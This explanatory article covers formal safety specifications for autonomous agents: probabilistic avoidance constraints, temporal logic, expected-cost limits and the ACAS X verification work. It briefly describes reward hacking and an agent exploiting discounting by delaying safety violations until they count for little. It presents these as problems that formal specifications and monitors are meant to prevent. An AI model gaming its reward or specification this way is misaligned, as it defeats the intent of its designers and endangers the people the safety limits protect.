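# Safety specifications for autonomous agents, and what a bound on the probability of failure cannot express

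## What is a probabilistic avoidance constraint?

A probabilistic avoidance constraint is a limit on the chance that an autonomous agent ever gets into a dangerous situation. The designer marks certain states as unsafe, chooses a number p such as 0.95 or 0.999, and requires the agent to avoid those states with probability at least p. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that systems behave as they should. Researchers now apply it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), lists autonomous vehicles, robotics, automated trading and power grids among the fields that need such guarantees.

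### A cart with two routes

An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as a robot, a vehicle controller, or a language model that operates software tools. For example, a cart might carry medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward by one of two routes. The short route runs through the main corridor and takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance of a collision at each step. The long route runs through the service wing and takes 30 steps, with a 0.1% chance at each step. A collision ends the trip, and for now we assume the cart cannot stay in the pharmacy.

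The usual model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here the cart's possible positions, plus "delivered" and "collision"), the actions available in each state and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The designer also labels each state with the simple facts that hold in it, such as *collision* or *delivered*, and writes the safety requirement in terms of these labels.

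A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. Goodall and colleagues define it as a function from everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over actions, so the choice can depend on the past and can be random. A run is one complete sequence of states, such as one trip for the cart. Together, the model and the policy determine the probability of every set of runs. The risk of a state under a given policy is the probability of ever entering an unsafe state from there.

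The cart completes the short route safely only if it avoids a collision on all ten steps, which has probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so the risk is about 9.6%. On the long route, the probability of avoiding a collision is 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.970, so the risk is about 3.0%. If the hospital requires at least a 95% chance of a trip without a collision, only the long route is acceptable.

A third kind of policy has the cart toss a weighted coin at the pharmacy door and take the short route, through the main corridor, on a fraction q of its trips. Its risk is then q × 9.56% + (1 − q) × 2.96%, which stays within the required 5% as long as q is at most 0.309. A designer who wants fast deliveries has a reason to choose this policy, because using the main corridor on about 31% of trips cuts the average trip from 30 steps to about 24. However, the constraint limits only the risk calculated before the coin toss.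 Trips through the main corridor still carry a 9.6% risk, and ruling this out would take something like a nested formula, with one probability bound inside another.

### The notation

Requirements on runs use a handful of temporal operators. "Next" refers to the step after the present one. "Eventually" means at some step, now or later, and "always" means at every step from now on. "Until" joins two conditions: the first must hold up to the moment when the second comes true, and the second must come true at some point. "Weak until" drops that last demand, so the first condition may also simply hold forever. In symbols, with ¬ for "not":

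| Formula | Name | A run satisfies it when | For the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| X a | next | a holds at the next step | X moving |
| F a | eventually | a holds at some step | F delivered |
| G a | always | a holds at every step | G ¬collision |
| a U b | until | b holds at some step, and a at every step before it | ¬enter U open |
| a W b | weak until | a U b holds, or G a holds | ¬enter W open |

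The last two rows concern a fire door on the cart's route. Both forbid the cart from entering before the door opens. If the door jams and the cart waits in front of it forever, the run satisfies the weak version but violates the strong one, even though the cart has done nothing wrong. Two of the operators are redundant, since F a means the same as *true* U a, and G a means the same as ¬F ¬a.

Formulas built from these operators alone belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), and each of them is true or false of a single run. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds a bound on probability. The formula P≥p(φ) is true in a state when the runs that start there satisfy φ with probability at least p, under the policy in question. The hospital's requirement becomes

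P≥0.95(G ¬collision)

and the general avoidance constraint is P≥p(G ¬unsafe). It is equivalent to a limit on failure, P≤1−p(F unsafe), and papers use both forms. PCTL also allows deadlines. P≥0.95(F≤30 delivered) requires the cart to arrive within 30 steps with probability at least 0.95, and the long route satisfies this too, with 97%.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

In 1977, Leslie Lamport introduced a distinction for computer programs that matters for what an avoidance constraint can and cannot do. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Goodall and colleagues call a finite sequence a bad prefix if no continuation of it satisfies the property. Formally, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. G ¬collision is a safety property because once the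 cart has collided, nothing it does later can make the run satisfy the constraint.

No finite sequence of labels can violate a liveness property for good. The standard example is F delivered, since a cart that has wandered for a thousand steps may still arrive at the next one if the model allows it. (The definition covers all conceivable sequences of labels, including ones that a particular MDP makes impossible.) Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, because "delivered within 30 steps" has failed for good at step 31 if the cart has not yet arrived. Some requirements mix the two. The formula ¬enter U open combines the safety property ¬enter W open with the liveness property F open, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property of runs splits into a safety part and a liveness part.

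An avoidance constraint sets a minimum probability that the simplest kind of safety property holds. If the cart has the option of staying in the pharmacy, it can satisfy P≥p(G ¬collision) for every p, including p = 1, by never setting off, because its risk of collision is then zero.

### The least achievable risk

Before asking which policy is best, a designer needs to know whether any policy can satisfy the constraint at all. That depends on the least risk achievable from the starting state. Write β(s) for the least risk from state s, over all policies. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the equation that determines it:

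β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise

β(s) = min over actions a of Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · β(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words: the least risk of a safe state is the average of the least risks of its successors, under the action that makes this average smallest.

The equation can have several solutions, and the least risk is the smallest of them. For example, the cart stays where it is in the state "delivered", so the equation there reduces to β(delivered) = β(delivered). Any probability satisfies this, but the true value is the smallest one, zero.

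Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution. It starts with β = 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, computes the right-hand side for every state, substitutes the results back in, and repeats. After n rounds, the value of a state is the lowest probability of failure *within n steps* that any policy can achieve. At the pharmacy, the value is 0.1% after one round, 1.0% after ten and 3.0% after thirty, and then stops changing. So no policy satisfies P≥0.98(G ¬collision) in this model unless we add the option to stay put.

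Value iteration approaches the least risk from below, so stopping early always underestimates it. After ten rounds the exact value for the cart is 0.996%, which would suggest that the cart can meet a 99% requirement, when the best it can do is 97%. Thirty rounds suffice in the cart's model, but in a model with loops the values may keep rising indefinitely. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require upper bounds that exceed the true least risk by no more than a chosen ε and that do not increase when one applies the right-hand side of the equation to them. Several refinements of value iteration, including interval iteration, produce such bounds, and a shield (a component that restricts the agent's actions) can safely rely on them. Linear programming solves the equation exactly and in polynomial time, but scales badly in practice. For the closely related constrained problems, Goodall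 and colleagues say it becomes intractable somewhere between roughly 10,000 and 100,000 states.

### Expected cost is a different constraint

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses another constraint. The designer assigns a cost c to each state and action, and limits the average total cost of a run:

E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ·c(s₁, a₁) + γ²·c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ d.

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later costs count for less. An MDP with such a limit on expected cost is called a constrained MDP. Goodall and colleagues call this the most popular way of modelling the problem, and *SGPC* (2026), a recent algorithm paper, still defines safe reinforcement learning this way. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) explains one practical reason: an expected cost is linear in the frequencies with which the agent visits states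 and takes actions, so a linear program can find the best policy when the model is known. Another reason is that learning algorithms need gradients, and methods for computing the gradients of expected costs have long been standard.

However, the constraint limits an average. Suppose the hospital has an isolation area that the cart can drive through but should avoid, and the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each step inside it. One policy enters the area in 1 run out of 100 and then stays for 100 steps. Another crosses a corner of the area for a single step in every run. Both have an expected cost of exactly 1, but the risk of entering the area is 1% under the first policy and 100% under the second.

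The same average can also hide the opposite fault. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy may offset rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs. Spending a hundred steps in the isolation area may well be worse than touching its corner on a hundred separate occasions. Which policy is preferable depends on the harm, but knowing that both costs equal 1 doesn't help anyone whose requirement is "stay out".

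If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, a limit of δ on the expected cost guarantees a risk of at most δ. Any run that enters the unsafe region then has a cost of at least 1, so the probability of such a run cannot exceed the expected cost. A limit of δ on the risk does not guarantee an expected cost of at most δ, because a run that enters the unsafe region may have a cost far above 1. The policy that enters the isolation area once in a hundred runs has a risk of 1%, but its expected cost is a hundred times a limit of 0.01.

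A cost limit of 1 or more therefore guarantees nothing about the risk. Suppose a benchmark allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000. An agent can meet this limit by spending 25 steps of every episode in the unsafe region, with a risk of 100%, or by being unsafe throughout one episode in 40, with a risk of 2.5%. To guarantee a risk of at most 5% through the cost alone, the benchmark would need a limit of 0.05, which is 500 times as strict. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) criticize cost limits more generally for allowing violations in every run as long as their amount stays below the threshold.

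Guarantees that hold "with high probability" can obscure the difference between a limit on expected cost and a bound on individual runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy its algorithm tries during learning keeps the expected cost within the limit d. That probability refers to randomness in the learning process, and the paper states that a single run may still cost more than d. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise distinguishes the expected-cost limit from a requirement that must hold at every time step and from a bound on the probability of staying safe throughout a run.

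### When the two constraints agree

Expected cost equals risk if a run can incur a cost of 1 only once. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, assume that an agent which enters the unsafe region never leaves it, and they charge a cost of 1 on entry and nothing afterwards. The total cost of a run is then 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not, so the average total cost is the probability of failure. A collision ends the cart's trip, so the expected number of collisions on the short route is already 0.096, which matches the 9.6% risk. For the isolation area, the designer would have to add one bit of memory to the state, recording whether the cart has been inside before, and charge only the first entry. Expected cost can therefore express an avoidance constraint exactly, although the cost functions people usually write do not.

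With discounting, the agreement no longer holds. If γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a collision. Goodall and colleagues point out that an agent can exploit this by delaying its violations until they count for almost nothing.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting weakens the guarantee. They consider runs of N steps, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a limit that allows δ/N per step, and discount the costs and the limit in the same way. Without discounting, a policy that meets the limit has a risk of at most δ. With discounting, the bound rises to δ·κ, where κ is the average of 1/γᵏ over the steps k = 0, …, N − 1. Their experiments with a humanoid robot use episodes of 500 steps. At that length, with δ = 5%, the bound is 6.5% when γ is 0.999, but it exceeds 100% when γ is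 0.99 and so guarantees nothing. A designer can restore the original bound by dividing the limit by κ, but this makes the constraint stricter.

How much performance does an agent lose if its designer enforces the strict cost limit in place of the risk limit itself? Chen and colleagues bound the loss. Let V be the best expected reward under a risk of at most δ, and V̂ the best under an expected number of unsafe steps of at most δ. Then

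V̂ ≤ V ≤ V̂ + λ·δ·(N − 1)/N.

The first inequality holds because every policy that meets the cost limit also meets the risk limit. For the second, consider the average share of safe steps in a run. The cost limit requires a share of at least 1 − δ/N, which is 99.995% when δ = 5% and N = 1,000 steps. A policy with a risk of δ guarantees only a share of 1 − δ, or 95%, because its failed runs might be unsafe throughout. The gap between the two shares is δ(N − 1)/N, and the multiplier λ is the rate, at the strict limit, at which reward grows as one lowers the required share. So the loss is small when λ is small, and it is zero at δ = 0. When λ is large, the bound is less informative than it looks, because λ itself depends on δ and may grow as δ shrinks. The proof also assumes that the agent's policy class can represent any policy.

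Lu and Yi study a more general constraint, which limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget d. With d = 0 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, this is the avoidance constraint. A larger budget permits brief violations while still limiting the chance of long ones. The policies that satisfy such a constraint do not, in general, form a convex set, so the designer can no longer use the linear program. Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state so that the probability can still be calculated step by step. The probability of exceeding the budget from a given state is the average of the same probability over the next states, each with the budget reduced by the cost just incurred. For avoidance, the remaining budget only has to record whether the run has already failed.

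Their main theorem concerns the number of observed transitions that a learner needs to find a policy that satisfies the constraint and falls short of a reference policy's reward by at most ε. The reference policy must itself satisfy the constraint with a margin ρ. Up to logarithmic factors the number grows as

|S|·|A|·(1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)),

where |S| and |A| count the states and actions, and no learner can do better in the worst case. The first term depends on ε and γ just as it does for an MDP with no safety constraint. A limit on probability is thus not inherently expensive in data. The theorem assumes, however, that some procedure can solve the planning problem once the data are in, and Lu and Yi do not claim that this takes polynomial time.

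Practice lags behind these results. Mestres and colleagues extended their algorithm and its theory to cover probability constraints directly, but found that training on the constraint itself tended to stall, possibly because each episode yields only one yes or no. They instead trained their humanoid robot and a small drone on a smoothed cost per step, and they acknowledge that the experiments did not meet some assumptions of the theory. They evaluated the resulting policies by plotting the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, which estimates the risk.

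## Why write an agent's safety requirement as a formula?

Most safety requirements begin as prose. Pilots have the Rules of the Air, British drivers have the Highway Code, and a hospital that buys a delivery cart will probably write a page of instructions for it. People can follow such texts because they use judgement where the rules are incomplete. An engineer who programs a machine has to decide those cases in advance, and a formula records the decisions. However, *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reports that industry still commonly relies on carefully worded prose, partly because practitioners find logical notation counter-intuitive.

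### Two readings of "keep a safe distance"

Suppose the instructions tell the cart to keep a safe distance from people, and everyone agrees that a safe distance is 2 metres. A strict reading is

G (distance ≥ 2),

which means that the gap never falls below 2 metres. A more forgiving reading allows the cart to recover:

G (distance < 2 → F≤2 distance ≥ 2).

The arrow stands for "if … then", so whenever the gap falls below 2 metres, the cart must restore it within two steps. Now suppose a nurse steps out of a doorway just in front of the cart, which stops and backs away:

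| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

This run violates the strict reading at step 2 but satisfies the recovery reading, because the gap is back above 2 metres by step 4.

The original sentence gave no sign that it had more than one reading, and the hospital may have meant neither of these. Under the strict reading, the cart fails whenever someone walks up to it, so no policy can guarantee success in a busy corridor. Under the recovery reading, the cart may drive to within a few centimetres of a patient and retreat any number of times. The hospital would probably prefer a rule that the cart never moves *towards* a person who is closer than 2 metres.

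Traffic law involves many such choices. Sogokon and colleagues describe how researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, tried to define precisely the "reasonable care" that drivers owe each other. One of Mobileye's rules is not to hit anyone from behind, and it defines the minimum gap between cars mathematically. Critics objected that a car following the rules avoids *causing* accidents, when it should avoid accidents altogether. Another group formalized a German rule that drivers who change lanes to overtake must not endanger anyone behind them. The group had to decide for themselves what "endanger" means, which a human learner is taught by a driving instructor.

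Formulas also have drawbacks. One textbook requirement is that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. As Sogokon and colleagues point out, this ordinary sentence becomes an unwieldy LTL formula, and errors in a formula that nobody can read may go unnoticed. NASA's requirements tool FRET is meant to avoid this problem by letting engineers write in a restricted form of English that has an exact translation into logic. Long documents are also difficult to formalize. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and a team that wanted to verify an uncrewed aircraft against them formalized only three short passages.

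### Why not just penalize collisions?

Instead of writing a formula, a designer using reinforcement learning could subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each collision. Suppose the cart loses 1 point for every step and C points for a collision. The main corridor saves 20 steps per trip and raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points, so it is the better choice when 0.066 × C is less than 20, or when C is below about 303. With a penalty of 250, the cart always takes the main corridor and breaks the hospital's 5% limit, while with a penalty of 400 it always takes the service wing.

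The threshold of 303 depends on how much the hospital values speed. If a ward needs its medicine sooner and the hospital doubles the cost of each step, the threshold rises to about 606. A cart trained with a penalty of 400 then switches to the main corridor, although nobody has changed their mind about collisions. Under P≥0.95(G ¬collision), the limit would stay at 5% whatever a step costs. Nor does any fixed penalty single out the policy that uses the main corridor on 31% of trips. Below the threshold the cart does best to use the corridor every time, above it never, and exactly at the threshold every mixture earns the same. (A limit on expected cost also stops the agent from buying risk with speed, but it has the weaknesses of an average.)

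Goodall and colleagues keep reward and safety separate in their tutorial's example, a small version of Pac-Man. The agent earns 100 points for collecting the food and loses 1 point otherwise. The ghost doesn't appear in the reward because avoiding it is a separate specification. They present specifications with a formal meaning as a remedy for reward misspecification and reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designer did not intend, but this works only to the extent that the formula is right.

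### What engineers can do with a formula

An exact requirement is useful at several stages of an agent's life. Take a rule from the European Train Control System, which Sogokon and colleagues quote. A "train trip" must trigger the emergency brake, and the brake must stay on until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the trip. One way to write it is

G (trip → (brake W (stopped ∧ acknowledged))),

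where ∧ means "and". Before the train runs, engineers can give this formula and a finite model of the train to a model checker, a program that examines every possible run. It either confirms the requirement or returns a run in which the brake comes off too early. If no controller exists yet, a synthesis algorithm can compute one from the same formula and model. During operation, a monitor needs to remember only whether a trip is still in force, and to raise an alarm if the brake is off in the meantime. Similar monitors can watch a language-model agent's calls to its software tools.

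Checking is automatic only for some models. For systems with continuous motion, such as aircraft, no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. Engineers often use theorem provers instead, which are programs that check a mathematical proof step by step and usually require much expert help.

### ACAS X

In a real case from aviation, one team optimized a system using penalties and another compared the result with a formula. Large airliners carry TCAS II, a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Congress made it compulsory after a light aircraft hit an airliner over Cerritos, California, in 1986, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), a trade-press article. Its intended successor, ACAS X, replaces the hand-written rules of TCAS with a large table of scores.

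The designers of ACAS X computed the table from an MDP. They gave a large negative value to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They gave a small negative value to every advisory (an instruction such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more"), because pilots dislike unnecessary interruptions. Dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, then produced a score for every advisory in every situation. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the table's entries and, apart from some additional rules, issues the advisory with the highest score.

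The table has about 29 million interpolation regions, which makes it too complex to verify directly. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead began without the table. They worked out the conditions under which an advisory is safe, then checked whether the table's advisories met them.

Consider an aircraft that is changing altitude at a rate v and receives an advisory to climb at a higher rate v\* or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a rate of at least a until the aircraft reaches v\*. The lowest path that complies with the advisory then has, after t seconds, the height

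h(t) = v·t + a·t²/2 while t < (v\* − v)/a, and

h(t) = v\*·t − (v\* − v)²/(2a) from then on.

Every other compliant path lies above this one. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every moment, the other aircraft is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the lowest path. The team wrote this condition in a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that, in the model, advisories that meet the condition never lead to a near mid-air collision. The condition contains no probabilities because it has to hold for every way the pilot might comply.

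Jeannin and colleagues then looked up the first advisory in 4,461,600 head-on encounters, combining 80 distances, 10 closing speeds, 33 differences in altitude and 13 vertical speeds for each aircraft. The advisory failed the test in 44,306 of them, about 1%. The paper gives 1.2%, which does not match its counts. In 11,524 of these cases, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have passed.

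In one of the failures, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The other aircraft is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while ours is climbing at 1,980. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft pass through the same altitude while they are still almost 2,000 feet apart, and ours ends up 560 feet above the other. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If our pilot levels off at once, at the quarter of g that the model assumes, our aircraft rises only about 70 feet more, and by the time the two meet, the other has descended to within roughly 30 feet of it.

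### A second definition of a safe advisory

In practice ACAS X might correct the advisory a few seconds later. The 2015 test ignored this possibility, because it required the first advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. When the researchers tried many of the failures on the full system, later advisories often resolved them. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore added a weaker test, which an advisory passes if some later advisory can still prevent the collision. They applied both tests to a newer version of the table and varied their assumptions about how quickly and how sharply pilots respond:

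| | 2015, safe alone | 2016, safe alone | 2016, correctable later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations examined | 4.46 million | about 196 billion | 648 billion |
| No available advisory passes | 11,524 | 10.4–13.5 billion | 11.0–14.2 billion |
| The table's advisory fails, but another passes | 32,782 | 14.8–15.5 billion | 32–899 million |

The choice of definition greatly affects the results. Almost 8% of the situations in the 2016 "safe alone" test had a bad advisory where a better one existed, but under the "correctable" test the figure is at most 0.14%. These are percentages of table entries, many of which describe very rare encounters, so they don't measure how likely a collision is.

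Some of the remaining failures still look serious. In one, our aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute with another aircraft 300 feet above it, descending faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. After that, no later advisory can guarantee separation in the model, because the strongest descent ACAS X can order is 2,500 feet per minute. An initial instruction to climb would have worked instead.

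Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. It assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions, straight flight by the other aircraft and a pilot who complies. It covers the table's entries but not the values interpolated between them. The tests can also reject a harmless advisory. The ACAS X team had already found the "do not climb" problem in simulation and were fixing it. Still, the formal definition made it possible to examine every entry of the table using a model that did not share the design's approximations.

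The designers were also not necessarily wrong to allow some advisories that are unsafe alone. A stricter table might interrupt pilots more often and make them less likely to follow advisories, which the proof assumes they do. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that ACAS X cuts nuisance alerts by 65% and the risk of a mid-air collision by 20%, and that fewer nuisance alerts make pilots more likely to react to a real one. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) continued the verification work using hybrid games, in which players with opposing aims control different parts of a system.

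### What happened to ACAS X

More than a decade after the first comparison, airliners still fly with TCAS II. The US technical standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, took effect in February 2020, and two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment. Yet nobody had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). By June 2026 Europe had approved the system but, according to AIN, no one had deployed it. A product manager at the manufacturer ACSS told the magazine that he expected deployment between 2035 and 2040, because the US requirement covers only newly certified types of aircraft.

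That timetable has come under pressure since January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board afterwards recommended ACAS X for new and existing airliners. Because the collision happened below the altitude at which TCAS suppresses its advisories, the board also asked for a study of whether ACAS Xa could safely keep issuing them at lower altitudes. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* lists such a study among the bill's provisions.

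The House and Senate reached an agreement in principle on aviation safety in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The agreement centres on ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. The bill was not yet law, and negotiators still had to settle the provisions on military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

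### "Safety" in engineering and in computer science

A proof that every advisory is safe would not have helped in Washington, where the aircraft were too low to receive one. Engineers consider a missing warning a safety problem. The FAA standard for ACAS Xa puts equipment failures that cause a missing advisory in the same severity class as those that cause a wrong one, and counts a late advisory as missing. Computer scientists use "safety" more narrowly, for requirements whose violation is always evident after finitely many steps, regardless of the harm involved.

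Sogokon and colleagues illustrate the difference with an oil drill. The drill string is a long column of pipes that turns a bit at the bottom of the well. If the bit repeatedly sticks and breaks free, the oscillations damage the pipes, so engineers treat their absence as a safety requirement. In the simplest form it reads

F G steady,

where "steady" means that the drill's angular velocity stays within bounds that are well above zero. The drill may stick a few times at first, but from some moment on it must turn steadily forever. To a computer scientist this is a liveness property, since a drill that has been sticking for an hour might still settle down. Yet a broken drill string is exactly the sort of accident a safety engineer worries about.

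Sogokon and colleagues use a requirement with a deadline, F≤T G steady, under which the drill must begin turning steadily within T time units and continue to do so. This is equivalent to requiring steady turning at every moment from T onwards. The avoidance requirement G steady would be wrong, because a drill that starts from rest violates it at the first step. As with the cart's delivery, the deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property.

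Engineers also distinguish functional safety, which concerns failures of hardware and software, from nominal safety, which concerns the decisions of a system that is working properly. Most formal specifications for autonomous vehicles, such as the absence of collisions, concern nominal safety. A car can satisfy such a formula in a model that assumes the brakes always work and still be dangerous because its real brakes sometimes fail.

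### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes using the same tools to control advanced AI. The proposed system has three components besides the AI. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, and may be a proof that covers all inputs or a weaker assurance.

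The ACAS X study fits this description on a small scale. Its world model was a set of equations of motion with bounds on the pilot's response, its specification was the absence of near mid-air collisions, and its verifier was KeYmaera. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the larger ambition through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began under Dalrymple's direction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a priority. It suggests that guarantees could cover only some modules of a system, and that engineers could extract part of what a neural network has learned and turn it into verified code. This would suit some skills better than others, since a physicist can program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered but not the algorithm she uses to recognize her mother.

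Sogokon and colleagues note that a proof about the uncrewed aircraft and the Rules of the Air is worth something only if the formulas capture what the rules mean and the model represents the real aircraft. Sceptics' two main objections are that either condition may fail, and both apply to the verification of any autonomous system.

### What if the specification is wrong?

Past attempts partly support this objection. Mobileye's rules were precise, but critics still thought they required the wrong thing. In the ACAS X study, experts working on a narrow problem first defined a safe advisory far more strictly than the system needed. Some requirements, such as those that refer to what a pilot of a given skill level could do, cannot be formalized at all. Engineers usually have no specification for a neural network, because nobody can write down, for example, exactly which arrangements of pixels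 show a pedestrian.

Defenders of formal specification can reply that an error in a formula is easier to find than an error in someone's unstated understanding of a sentence. Jeannin and colleagues discovered that their first definition was too strict by applying it to millions of cases and examining the disagreements. The framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, so designers who are unsure what a rule means need not commit to one reading. This helps if the set includes an acceptable reading. For neural networks, Sogokon and colleagues cite a proposal to specify the whole vehicle's behaviour and derive requirements for its components from that.

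I have found no comparable requirement for broad harms. Aviation experts had agreed that aircraft should stay more than 500 feet apart before anyone formalized the rule, but there is no such agreement on what it would mean for a general-purpose AI to avoid harming society.

### What if the model doesn't match the world?

A proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model's assumptions hold, which is harder to judge when the model is learned. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. Many current AI agents have no model to prove anything about. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) observes that agents built on large language models now work with tools and environments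 for which nobody specified a complete model of the task in advance.

The main reply is that a model can be incomplete as long as it is conservative. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a world model that covers all the effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates the range of what might happen. The ACAS X proof, for example, allowed for every pilot response within certain limits instead of predicting how a pilot would respond.

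However, cautious assumptions can lead to unnecessary design changes. In the 2016 study, with the longest response delays, Jeannin and colleagues found 32 million uncorrectable advisories when they assumed that pilots hardly accelerate before they begin to comply. The number rose to 899 million when they allowed accelerations of up to half of g during the delay and more variation in how sharply pilots comply. They remark that such strong accelerations may be unrealistic. A designer who insisted on a guarantee under these assumptions would have to change many advisories that are probably harmless.

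Another reply is to measure the mismatch. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned models with a measurable abstraction error. If the error has a known bound, a designer can add that bound to the risk calculated in the model. So far the proposal is a vision supported by separate results, and the *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that sound abstractions of physical laws are still difficult to construct.

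Critics have shown that every guarantee of this kind is conditional. Advocates accept this, since their own definition makes the guarantee relative to a world model. The critics have not shown that the conditions are impossible to meet in every domain. The ACAS X work suggests that useful formal analysis is possible where a few equations can describe the relevant physics and experts already agree on what counts as an accident. Neither condition currently holds for an agent that reads email and runs code for a company, although narrower requirements, such as never deleting a file without permission, may still be achievable.

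## Which richer requirements can be rewritten as avoidance?

An avoidance constraint, written P≥p(G ¬unsafe), can express many rules about the past as well as rules about where an agent may be, provided the model's states record the relevant part of the past. Research papers often use it only for rules about the current state. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021), for example, mostly deals with formulas P≥p(G φ) in which φ combines simple facts about that state.

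Suppose the hospital also lets an agent run an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein. One of its rules is that the agent must acknowledge every alarm within two steps:

G (alarm → F≤2 acknowledged).

The pump's current state does not show whether a run has broken this rule. A sounding alarm is acceptable if it has just started and a violation if it started two steps ago.

### A memory with four states

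For the alarm rule, a bad prefix (a beginning that no continuation can rescue) is any sequence with an alarm and no acknowledgement at that step or the next two. To spot one as soon as it occurs, a monitor only has to remember how much time remains for the oldest outstanding alarm. A deterministic finite automaton can do this. It has a finite number of memory states and a fixed table that gives the next memory state from the present one and the label it has just read:

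| Memory state | No alarm, no acknowledgement | Alarm, no acknowledgement | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | two steps left | idle |
| two steps left | one step left | one step left | idle |
| one step left | violated | violated | idle |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The recovery reading of "keep a safe distance" is the same rule with different labels. Being closer than 2 metres is the alarm, and being at least 2 metres away is the acknowledgement. When the nurse stepped out in front of the cart, the automaton would have gone through the states "idle", "idle", "two steps left", "one step left", "idle" and "idle". One more step within 2 metres would have led to "violated".

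A deadline of k steps needs k + 2 memory states, so a 30-step deadline needs 32. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), which uses the same technique, counts 31 for a similar rule in a submarine game. That would be correct if the step that triggers the deadline counted as the first of the 30.

The wording of a rule can affect the size of the automaton far more than the length of its deadline does. In the table, one acknowledgement clears every outstanding alarm. If each acknowledgement cleared only the oldest one, the automaton would have to track which of the last 30 steps had an alarm that is still outstanding, which makes 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. The stricter rule can still be written as avoidance, but it is hardly usable in this form.

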